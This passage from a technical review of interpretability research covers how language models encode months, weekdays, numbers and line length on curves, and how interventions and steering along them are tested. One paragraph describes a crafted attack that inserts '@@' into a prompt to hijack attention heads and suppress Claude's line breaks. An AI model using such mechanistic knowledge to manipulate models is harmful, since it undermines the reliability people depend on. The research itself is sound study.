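The synthetic tests don't remove the difficulty, because their data are sums of lines and curved shapes, as block-sparse featurizers assume. A high score shows that the method works when that assumption is true. To measure how often the method finds structure that isn't there, researchers should also run it on synthetic data made only of lines, only of unordered clusters or only of trees, and report how many curves it finds. They could do the same with random points that have the same covariance as a real model's activations but no other structure. If the random points yield as many circles as the activations do, the covariance alone accounts for the circles.

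Methods that use labels need a control with scrambled labels. If months in a random order fit a circle nearly as well as months in calendar order, the fit is weak evidence that the activations follow the calendar. Jerpelea could check every order for his eight hidden states, but twelve months have almost 20 million circular orders, so a researcher would have to test a sample.

Description length is more informative than reconstruction alone because it penalizes a method for extra flexibility. Fel and colleagues applied it to blocks and single directions, and it could also be applied to curves, trees and clusters. But a short description can still be wrong, since the true shape may not be among the candidates.

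Predicting a value that the method has never seen is the hardest control to pass by accident. Appapogu and colleagues partly tested this by fitting the weekday curve with some days missing. The score fell from 1.93 to 1.84 on Gemma 3 27B, from 1.71 to 1.69 on Llama and from 1.73 to 1.64 on Qwen. The drops are small, but the score does not measure whether a missing day appears at its proper place on the curve. A stricter test would fit the curve without Thursday, insert the point halfway between Wednesday and Friday, and count how often the model writes "Thursday".

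## Whether models compute with the shapes found in them

Even when researchers recover a shape correctly, later layers may ignore it or use only part of it. Researchers have traced three computations in language models closely enough to tell whether the model uses the shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates one curve against another to judge how much room is left on a line of text. Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by doing the addition on circles that represent numbers, rather than by rotating the circle that represents months. Qwen2.5-7B represents numbers on a curve but compares two of them along single directions.

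### Readable information and used information

Suppose a linear probe can predict from an activation which month a prompt mentions. The researcher fitted the probe's weights, and the next layer may not compute a similar weighted sum. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

The usual intervention takes two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October". The researcher runs the model on both, and in the first run replaces part of one activation with the same part from the second. If that part carries the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer as if the question were about two months after October, and say December. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two activations, and let the columns of R be k perpendicular directions of length one. The new activation is

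h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Here Rᵀh₂ lists the second activation's k coordinates along those directions. The formula swaps these coordinates and leaves everything perpendicular to the directions unchanged. The success rate is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

The directions can come from principal components, from a probe, or from a search for the R that makes the swap work most often. Distributed alignment search, one such method, keeps the model fixed and trains only R. Because it optimises R for successful swaps, it can find directions that change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Researchers should therefore measure the success rate on prompt pairs the search didn't use, and preferably have other evidence as well.

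A high success rate shows that changing this part is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs the part. Researchers test necessity by removing it, but other parts of the network sometimes compensate. The swap also doesn't identify which operation the model performs. If October replaces April before the calculation starts, the answer should change whether the model rotates a circle, converts months to numbers or looks up the answer in something like a table.

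### The first test on the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues ran the first causal test on these circles in 2024. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and found the circle on the token for the starting day in many layers but not all. To locate the circle, they reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted linear maps from these to the cosine and sine of each day's angle. When they changed the circular part of the activation to match a different day, the answers shifted towards those for that day.

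Both models therefore use the circular part to identify the day or month the question starts from. The test doesn't show that they add by turning the circle, because it changed an input to the calculation rather than a step within it. It also didn't examine whether positions between two weekdays mean anything, which Gupta and colleagues later disputed.

### Finding the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, such as old emails and source code. In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the model should start a new line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would have fit. Tokens don't come with their lengths, so the model has to compute the current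 line's length, the document's line width, the room left and the length of the next word. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the activations for different counts, like those for historical years, do not lie along a single direction. The team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

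Two interventions tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional region. Removing the region made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, the team also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

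Attention heads find the remaining space by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. A head scores each earlier token with the inner product of two vectors, one computed from the current token's activation and the other from the earlier token's, and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. To detect that a line is nearly full, a head needs a score that peaks when the count is slightly below the width, whatever the width is.

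A simplified version shows why one direction can't do this. Put every count and every width on a circle of radius one, with two degrees per character, and let the line width be 50. Rotating the counts forward by 16 degrees, or eight characters, moves the peak from 50 to 42:

| Character count | Single direction (count × width) | Circle, not rotated | Circle, rotated by 16° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
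| 42 | 2,100 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If the count is represented along a single direction, the score keeps rising with the count. Stretching or shifting the numbers changes how steeply it rises but never produces a peak. The same 16-degree rotation also works for a width of 80 and puts the peak at 72. The peak in this example is broad. The real curves have extra dimensions, which help to distinguish neighbouring counts.

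Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of several heads. Before a head transformed them, the vectors for a count and a width were most similar when the count equaled the width, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, they were most similar when the count was a little below the width, with a cosine similarity of nearly 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

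One rotated head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters, because its output falls on both sides of a peak. The first head, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. The model combines several heads with different rotations, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which each number of remaining characters has its own position. Interventions on this curve gave the same kind of result as those on the character count.

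The last step, determining whether the next word fits, is simpler. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular regions, with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary did this with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model thus uses a curve to estimate the space left and a nearly linear rule to determine whether the word fits.

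The swaps show that the model uses the six-dimensional region. The heads' weights are strong evidence that it uses the curve's shape, and not just some direction within the region, because the weights determine what a head does with its input. The account also led to a successful attack. Some of the heads that count characters also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, these heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they inserted had only a moderate effect. A few were very disruptive, and most of those were related to code or delimiters.

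Gurnee and colleagues found the curves through sparse features, ten of which each respond to a range of character counts. Their first attempts, with one-dimensional probes and swaps, had gone badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They stress that the features describe the same object as the curve but divide it into more pieces. How the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width is still unknown.

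### Adding months as numbers

Months look like a better candidate for computation by rotation than character counts do. If January is at 30 degrees and each later month adds 30, August is at 240. Adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees, which gives 420, or 60 after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle for February, so rotation gives the answer without the intermediate sum 8 + 6 = 14.

Studies have found that language models use circles to add ordinary numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that when GPT-J and Phi-2 add, the outputs of their last 15 layers are concentrated in waves that repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark then gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B every addition problem with two numbers from 0 to 99. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for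 AI and physics, these models represent each number on a helix that turns at several frequencies, and they add by combining the helices for the two numbers, much as one adds angles on a clock.

Each circle in such a system gives the remainder after division by its period. This is 6 + 8, with full turns removed:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
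| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The first three circles show that the sum is even and ends in 4. The fourth rules out 4 and 24 but not 34, and circles with periods of 50 and 100 settle the rest. A network stores coordinates, not angles, so it has to combine them by multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

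sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On the circle with period 10, 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 8 is at (0.31, −0.95). The first formula gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 4, which is at 144 degrees.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama 3.1 8B uses these number circles for months, weekdays and hours too. The model does the addition at the prompt's last token, where the number of months to add arrives at about layer 15 and the starting month apparently follows in layer 18. Layer 18's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token's activation separately, then combines them. Just before this MLP, swaps could change the starting month in 93% of test pairs and the number of months to add in 98%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result became available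 instead.

If the model calculated by rotating the month circle, the circle should be present where the calculation happens. The researchers found it at the month's own token in successive layers. At the last token, however, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

The errors are also evidence against rotation. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other. Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, as in "three months after June", but it was right only 68% of the time when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was above 24.

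The most direct evidence comes from swaps between tasks. The researchers took the part of the activation that carries the result of "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months. If the model represents its intermediate result as 14, it should answer February whatever the original question was. It did so about as often as it answers month questions correctly on its own. The researchers also inserted results from month questions into plain sums. The result of "six months after August", for example, made the model write 14. Counting cases where it wrote 114, the model produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month. Questions with the same month as their answer but sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, which a position on the month circle could not distinguish. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct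 sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one of six periods: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the right place on that period's circle. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In 17 of the 28, one reading mostly tracks the starting value while the other tracks the amount to add. The formulas above require multiplication, but the study doesn't show that the neurons carry out those formulas term by term.

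Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% on month questions that stay within one year, and from 95% to 24% on plain sums. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 78% on the month questions and 86% on the sums. Removing only the two neurons that track odd and even numbers moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which suggests that the small circles help to tell close numbers apart.

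*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a Goodfire post by the same team, relies more on steering. The team fitted number circles on plain sums and used them to set the intermediate result in month questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, and the team concluded that "the proof is in the steering". But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, as they partly concede in a footnote, and the method largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. The swaps and the removal of neurons are better evidence because neither needed enlarged activations.

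Weekdays fit less neatly. The swaps worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, and the steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They had no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and most of the circles used for weekdays have periods of 2, 5 and 10, on which 0 and 10 are the same point.

The results cover one model and questions that add forwards. They do not contradict Engels and colleagues' measurements, which concern other models and the token for the starting day. A model could use the month circle to recognise August and then convert August to 8. How Llama converts 14 back to February is unknown.

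### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked which part of a number's geometry Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to pick the larger of two numbers. One of the team works at Goodfire, and the title answers Gurnee and colleagues'. The prompt was "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", with other pairs of two-digit numbers in the same places. In layer 13, the activations for the first number lie on a visible curve. The model nevertheless does most of the comparison with one direction per number:

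1. At the first number's token, the position along a direction u gives the number's size.
2. One attention head, the one numbered 14 in layer 14, copies this to the second number's token, where it appears along a new direction v₁.
3. The second number's size is already there, along a direction v₂ that is nearly perpendicular to v₁. The activation now contains f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and each f is a curved but steadily rising function.
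4. This sum is a point in a plane. Pairs with a larger first number lie on one side of a boundary and pairs with a larger second number on the other.
5. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 work out which side the point is on and record the answer along a single direction.

To test what the model computes, the team ran it on (12, 61) but replaced the position along u with the one from (99, 61). The model then gave 12 as the maximum. The swap had made it treat the first number as the larger one, so it copied the first number in its input.

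Across 400 test examples, swapping u alone produced the predicted answer 94% of the time. Swapping the coordinates in the plane of v₁ and v₂ worked 81% of the time when the first number differed between the two runs and 95% when the second did. Moving a point around the plane also switched the model's choice near the boundary.

The model compares the two numbers in two steps, although a flat boundary would be enough to decide the comparison in one. Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve neurons, six from each layer, were in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. In layer 14, some of these neurons compare the numbers only within a certain range, and others only detect that the numbers are in a range. The layer 15 neurons combine these partial results and respond positively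 whenever the second number is larger and negatively otherwise. When the team held the 12 neurons at their original values, swaps in the plane became much less effective.

With three numbers, the model again adds up one direction per number. At each new number, it records whether that number is the largest so far, and a later attention head uses these records to find the answer. The evidence here is weaker because in some cases the swaps changed the output probabilities but hardly ever changed the answer.

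We should be cautious about u because swapping the whole layer 13 activation at the first number's token, which includes the part along u, worked only 7% of the time. Either something else in the activation cancels the effect of u, or the search found a direction whose effect is stronger than in normal use. The search can overfit. With 16 fitting examples, it reached 100% on those and 69% on new ones, so the team used 128. Other parts of the account don't depend on the search. The direction v₂ is the first principal component at its position, and swapping it alone worked 79% of the time. The findings on the head and the neurons are also independent evidence for the mechanism. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

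The choice of examples may matter more. In all the two-digit swaps, the numbers differed by more than 10, so their first digits also differed. A rough estimate of size along one direction is enough to separate 99 from 61. Qwen answers every pair of different two-digit numbers correctly, including 41 and 43, but the swaps did not test how it handles such close pairs. The finer parts of the curve could still matter there, as they do in line-breaking, where the model has to tell one character count from the next.

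### Predicting which part an operation uses

The three models use their curves and circles in different ways, so a geometric theory has to explain operations as well as concepts. Given a shape and a task, it should predict which directions, planes or curves the model will use, and at which layer and token.

The task itself can provide part of the answer. To decide which of two numbers is larger, a model needs only their order, which one direction per number preserves. To detect that a count is eight below a width, it needs a score that peaks at that difference, which takes at least two dimensions. This reasoning fits both the comparison study and the line-breaking study, including the last step of line-breaking, which also determines which of two quantities is larger. Both models represent the two quantities they compare in nearly perpendicular directions or regions. That might be a general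 rule for comparisons, but the evidence comes from only two models, and researchers noticed the pattern only after they had the results.

The months example shows that the task alone isn't enough to predict how a model will compute. Rotating the month circle would be the simplest solution, since it takes only two dimensions and works across the end of the year. Llama has the circle but doesn't use it for the addition, which makes it considerably less accurate. Goodfire explains that a network has a limited number of parameters, so training favours reusing an existing mechanism. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that Llama is poor at explicit remainder sums with 7, 12 and 24. Llama had a good mechanism for ordinary addition and apparently none for cyclic addition. But Goodfire proposed this explanation after the result had surprised the team. To predict the result, they would have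 had to know which other skills the model had learned and which of them it would reuse. *Arithmetic in the Wild* points out that small networks trained only on cyclic addition do use the kind of circular arithmetic one would expect from the month circle, so the same question about the same concept can lead to different computations depending on what else the model was trained to do.

No current account makes this prediction in general. Co-occurrence statistics predict that months form a circle but not what later layers do with it. The theory of belief states comes closer because it specifies the update as well as the shape, but different mechanisms can carry out the same update. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that models make errors when adding several numbers because internal noise pushes a continuous carry value over a threshold. This connects geometry to failures, but only for a mechanism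 that researchers have already studied.

The successful predictions are more local. After finding one rotated head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that they would find others, because a single head could not produce the curve they saw in the output. Their choice of "@@" was also a prediction, though they based it on the heads' behaviour in other text as well as on the geometry.

Questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before February, could similarly test the addition account. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves them out. If Llama subtracts as it adds, it gets 2 − 4 = −2 and has to convert a negative number into a month, so its errors should cluster on questions where the count passes January. If it instead rotates around the month circle, passing January should make no difference.

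## What happens when an activation is moved along a curve

To control a model through its representation geometry, we need to know how the output changes when an activation moves a given distance along a curve. Daniel Wurgaft, Can Rager and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, measured this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They found that moving along a fitted curve takes the output through Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while moving in a straight line makes it jump. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues replied that the parts of the weekday curve between the days don't correspond to anything the model represents. The results are compatible because they mostly come from different places in the model and test different things.

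### Fitting the two curves

The weekday experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, has five steps:

1. Ask the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", with every starting day and every number from one to seven. Record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, and the probabilities for the next token.
2. Group the questions by their correct answer and average each group. This gives seven average activations and seven average outputs.
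3. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and fit a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the seven averages and closes into a loop.
4. Fit a second curve through the seven average outputs in behaviour space, where each point is a probability distribution. Here a distribution has eight entries, one for each day and one for all other tokens together.
5. Choose two days, replace the activation with each of 50 points along a path between them, and average the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

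Linear steering and manifold steering differ only in how they choose the path. If h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two days and t runs from 0 to 1, the paths are

linear: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the days' positions along the curve and s converts a position into an activation.

Another version of the method adds a displacement to the activation, which keeps more of what the prompt contributed. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of models that generate images from text, gives the displacement as

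γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

where e(x) is the activation's current position on the learned curve γ, and α is how far to move. On a straight line γ(z) = c + zw, this comes to αw wherever the activation starts, which is ordinary linear steering. On a bend, the same α produces a different displacement at each starting point.

### Measuring distance in behaviour space

To compare outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance. For distributions p and q it is

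d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Between 90% Monday with 10% Tuesday and the reverse, it is 0.63. But a model certain of Monday is at distance 1 both from one certain of Tuesday and from one certain of Thursday. The measure therefore barely distinguishes between pairs of distributions that hardly overlap. To fix this, the team adds up many short steps along the behaviour curve, which places Thursday further from Monday than Tuesday is.

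They compute on-curve distances in activation space in the same way, using ordinary distance for the short steps. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and on-curve distances in behaviour space:

| Task | On-curve distance in activation space | Straight-line distance in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters, C to Z | 0.999 | 0.71 |
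| Ages, 10 to 100 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Letters and ages lie on open curves, and the questions about them also involve addition, such as finding the age of someone five years older than Alice.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Long distances dominate a correlation over all pairs, so it mostly reflects whether the points are in the same order on both curves. If 24 letters were evenly spaced on one curve and the gaps on the other alternated between one unit and two, the correlation would still be about 0.999. For letters and ages, the researchers also supplied the order, and joining any two sets of points in the same order makes distances along the two curves increase together. Repeating the test with a scrambled order, the same in both spaces, would show how much of the correlation comes from imposing a shared order.

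The correlations also don't measure what the model does between two days, which only the steering experiments test. The team included intermediate points for most tasks, but took them from the two fitted splines and did not run the model on them.

### Steering along the curve and along the line

Manifold steering moved probability steadily from each value to the next. Linear steering made probability jump between values that are not neighbours, which the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single value of the concept.

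To put a number on this, the team measured how far each output was from the nearest point q on the behaviour curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance,

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added this up over the 50 points of the path. The reverse test in the last two columns is explained below.

| Task | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, linear steering | Reverse test, R² | Straight line, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
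| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Linear steering departs from natural outputs about 2.8 times as much as manifold steering on average, but the size of the departures varies widely between tasks. Dividing the weekday scores by 50 gives 0.007 per point for manifold steering and 0.019 for linear steering. This is about what would result if 1% and 4% of the probability, respectively, had gone to tokens that never appear on the behaviour curve. For ages, the equivalent shares are 19% and 42%, so even manifold steering departs from natural outputs by a fair amount.

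A simplified calculation shows why the straight line fails so close to the output. A model turns its final activation into one score per token and then applies the softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If layers 29 to 32 did nothing except pass the activation on, a straight line between two activations would multiply the two distributions together in changing proportions. At the midpoint, each token's probability would be proportional to the square root of the product of its two endpoint values:

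| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of path | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| End of path | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Midpoint | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Monday and Thursday end up less likely because each is very unlikely at one end. The unrelated tokens, here assumed to be the same at both ends, are unlikely at both but very unlikely at neither, so they end up most likely. The real model has four more layers, but this example reproduces the failure the team observed and assumes nothing about circles. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study this last step in general. They argue that distances between activations that feed a softmax should reflect the distributions those activations produce, and they derive a steering method that changes a target concept while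 disturbing others as little as possible.

The spline avoids the problem largely because it passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we should expect roughly the usual output for each day. A path made of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday would have the same advantage. Comparing that path with the spline would show whether the smooth bend matters or only the points along it, but the paper compares the spline with a single straight line.

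Another difference is that linear steering overwrote the prompt's whole activation, while manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components. This should not matter for weekdays, because 49 activations vary in at most 48 dimensions, which 64 components can fully capture. For months and ages, which have 84 and 909 questions, some of linear steering's disadvantage could come from overwriting the rest of the activation.

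### From outputs back to activations

In the reverse test, the team chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started with a straight line and adjusted this activation path within 32 principal components until the model's outputs matched the target at 20 points. The search never used the activation curve, but it found a path closer to that curve than the straight line was. The R² values in the table measure this closeness, where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve.

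This is harder to explain away than the correlations, because the search could have found other routes to the same outputs. It did tend to find some, so for months, letters and ages the team added a small penalty on the length of the activation vector to keep the search away from what they call a "high-norm shortcut". The weekday result needed no penalty. The score also ignores any difference between the paths that lies outside the directions in which the activation curve extends. The R² for ages is 0.47, so those two paths are related but far from identical.

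### Three definitions of the shortest path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all of these methods as shortest paths, or geodesics, under different measures of distance. A measure assigns a matrix G(h) to each activation h, which sets the cost of a small move in each direction from there. The length of a path π is

L = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

where π′(t) is the direction and speed of movement. They consider three choices of G.

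The flat measure is G = I, the identity matrix. Every move costs its ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line.

The density-based measure makes movement expensive where the model's own activations are rare:

G(h) = I / (α e^(−E(h)) + β)

Here e^(−E(h)) is large where natural activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. Suppose e^(−E(h)) is scaled to be 1 on a circle of radius one and 0 inside it, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01. Distances along the circle then keep their ordinary length, while distances through the middle are multiplied by ten. Between opposite points, the path around the circle has length 3.14 and the path straight across has length 20, so the shortest path follows the circle.

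The third measure "pulls back" distances from behaviour space. If F is the map from activations to outputs, J(h) is its Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes when each activation number changes. With g as the measure of distance between outputs,

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

The penalty for a move now depends on how much it changes the output. Moves that don't change the output have almost no penalty, only the small constant ε. Most moves are of this kind because the outputs vary in only a few dimensions, while the activation has 4,096.

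The paper's central claim is that the density-based and pulled-back measures give approximately the same paths, so the activation curve and the behaviour curve are two images of one conceptual geometry. The reverse test supports this claim, but only as strongly as its R² values indicate. The density-based formula mostly helps interpret the results, because the team steered along the spline and did not estimate how common activations are at each point. The team assumed that natural activations occur on the spline between the averages, and this is the assumption in dispute.

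### Surfaces and a rolling car

The same method works for concepts with two dimensions. The team used word grids that a model learns from a random walk in its prompt, with 2,048 words of context, and fitted a surface through the average activations for a five-by-five grid. Distances along the surface in activation space and behaviour space had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a nine-by-nine cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering across the surface could change the model's horizontal position on the grid while largely leaving its vertical position alone, and vice versa. The result is useful because the arrangement exists only in the prompt, but the team still had to supply each word's place on the grid to fit the surface.

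Their other example is the network that predicts the next image of a car rolling about in a valley. The car's position is truly continuous, and the researchers fitted the curve to activations from 100 simulated runs that covered the range of positions. In activation space the curve almost forms a loop, because the network gives similar activations to a car at the left-hand wall and a car at the goal. Straight-line distance in activation space is therefore a poor guide to position. Its correlation with distance along the curve in behaviour space is only 0.06, compared with 0.996 for distance along the curve in activation space.

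This last pair of numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. The "behaviour" in the car experiment is a set of probabilities for different car positions, not the predicted image. The team calculated these probabilities from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position. Both sides of the comparison therefore come from the same activations, so a strong match is almost guaranteed. The reverse test has the same problem. The predicted images are independent evidence, and they stay coherent along the curve but not along the straight line.

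### Seven states in a circle

Gupta and colleagues ask what lies on the curve between two weekdays. They use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They argue that to support this assumption, researchers need to show that the model produces intermediate activations on natural inputs, and that these activations affect later layers as intermediate values should.

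If the concept is time through the week, its values form a circle, and Modell's definition of a representation manifold requires the activations to change continuously with the time. But if the concept is just the seven days, its values are separate points, and the definition doesn't imply a curve.

Earlier research on stable regions suggested a way to test this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took the activation just after the first layer and moved it from its value on one prompt towards its value on another. The output hardly changed for much of the way (a stretch researchers call an activation plateau), then changed quickly at a boundary. Untrained networks had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured how far an activation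 can move before a later layer changes by a set amount, and used this to test whether artificial activations behave like real ones. Gupta and colleagues reason similarly that if the points between days on the weekday curve are activations the model would produce itself, small changes there should have as little effect as small changes at the days.

They steered at the weekday's own token in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect in a late layer. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

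| Model | Moving along the ring | Moving outwards | Moving in a random perpendicular direction | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The low-sensitivity regions extend outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, which is where the paper's title comes from.

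The first column shows that the effect of moving around the ring comes in steps. Some unevenness is expected, since the switch from Monday to Tuesday has to happen somewhere. The last column is a better test of whether the days lie on plateaus, because a plateau should be flat in every direction. The difference in that column is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and close to zero in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for steps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the points between the days are unnatural.

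The team considered whether the steps arise only because the vocabulary contains seven day names. When they removed the day names from the output, the effect was much smaller, but sensitivity still rose and fell seven times around the ring.

### Looking for something in the gaps

The other half of the paper is a search for inputs that might put an activation between two days. Time of day is an obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards Sunday. Clock times also shift it, but only by a small fraction of the gap between neighbouring days.

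The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. To test which part of the activation it uses, the team gave Llama sentence openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The team then moved the activation the same distance along the difference between late and early times, after removing the part of that difference that ran along the ring. This made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on the direction of the move. This is the clearest result in the paper, because it rules out the idea that the gaps between weekdays represent times of day and identifies where that information is instead.

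Uncertainty is the second candidate, since an activation between two days would be a natural way to represent doubt about which is meant. As sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became less certain, activations mostly stayed near the spoke of one day and moved towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. The team separated the activations into two groups before averaging, because if half lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their overall average falls in between, where there may be no activations.

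The evidence is least clear for neighbouring days, which is the case that matters most. In the alternative wordings that the team tried, the two spokes were too close for the groups to separate cleanly. Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless found supporting evidence in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where they made the questions harder by adding up to 20 days. Each range of numbers gave its own circle of days, and the circles formed a rough cylinder. Moving round a circle changed the day, while moving between circles changed how uncertain the answer was. In both studies, uncertainty has a direction separate from the ring.

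For natural text, Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday. At first the activations did not form seven clean groups, because those for any one day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. The team then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven groups appeared. The preceding text had therefore moved the whole ring without turning it, since a turn moves each day in a different direction and would have survived the subtraction.

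So natural text leaves the gaps empty only in a ring that moves with its context. If natural activations are rare between Monday and Tuesday, the density-based measure should assign a large distance to that stretch too, and the shortest path may not follow the ring. The spline connects the days by assumption, and no one has measured the density of natural activations along it between days at the last token, where Wurgaft and colleagues steer.

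This search is also limited because all the excerpts end in one of seven tokens, so only the preceding words could have moved an activation into a gap. Using expressions that refer to a stretch of days, such as "the weekend" or "midweek", would be a fairer test of whether the gap can be filled.

An empty region may still be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that an input halfway between two token embeddings has its own meaning for a model, although most such inputs never occur in training. This finding is about straight lines between input embeddings, not weekday curves, but it means that researchers have to test what an intermediate point does as well as whether it occurs.

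### What late-layer steering can show

The two teams agree that steering late in the network changes the output smoothly, but they disagree about what this means. Gupta and colleagues also saw a smooth change when they steered at layer 28. When they repeated the early-layer test with Wurgaft's questions, the output again changed in steps.

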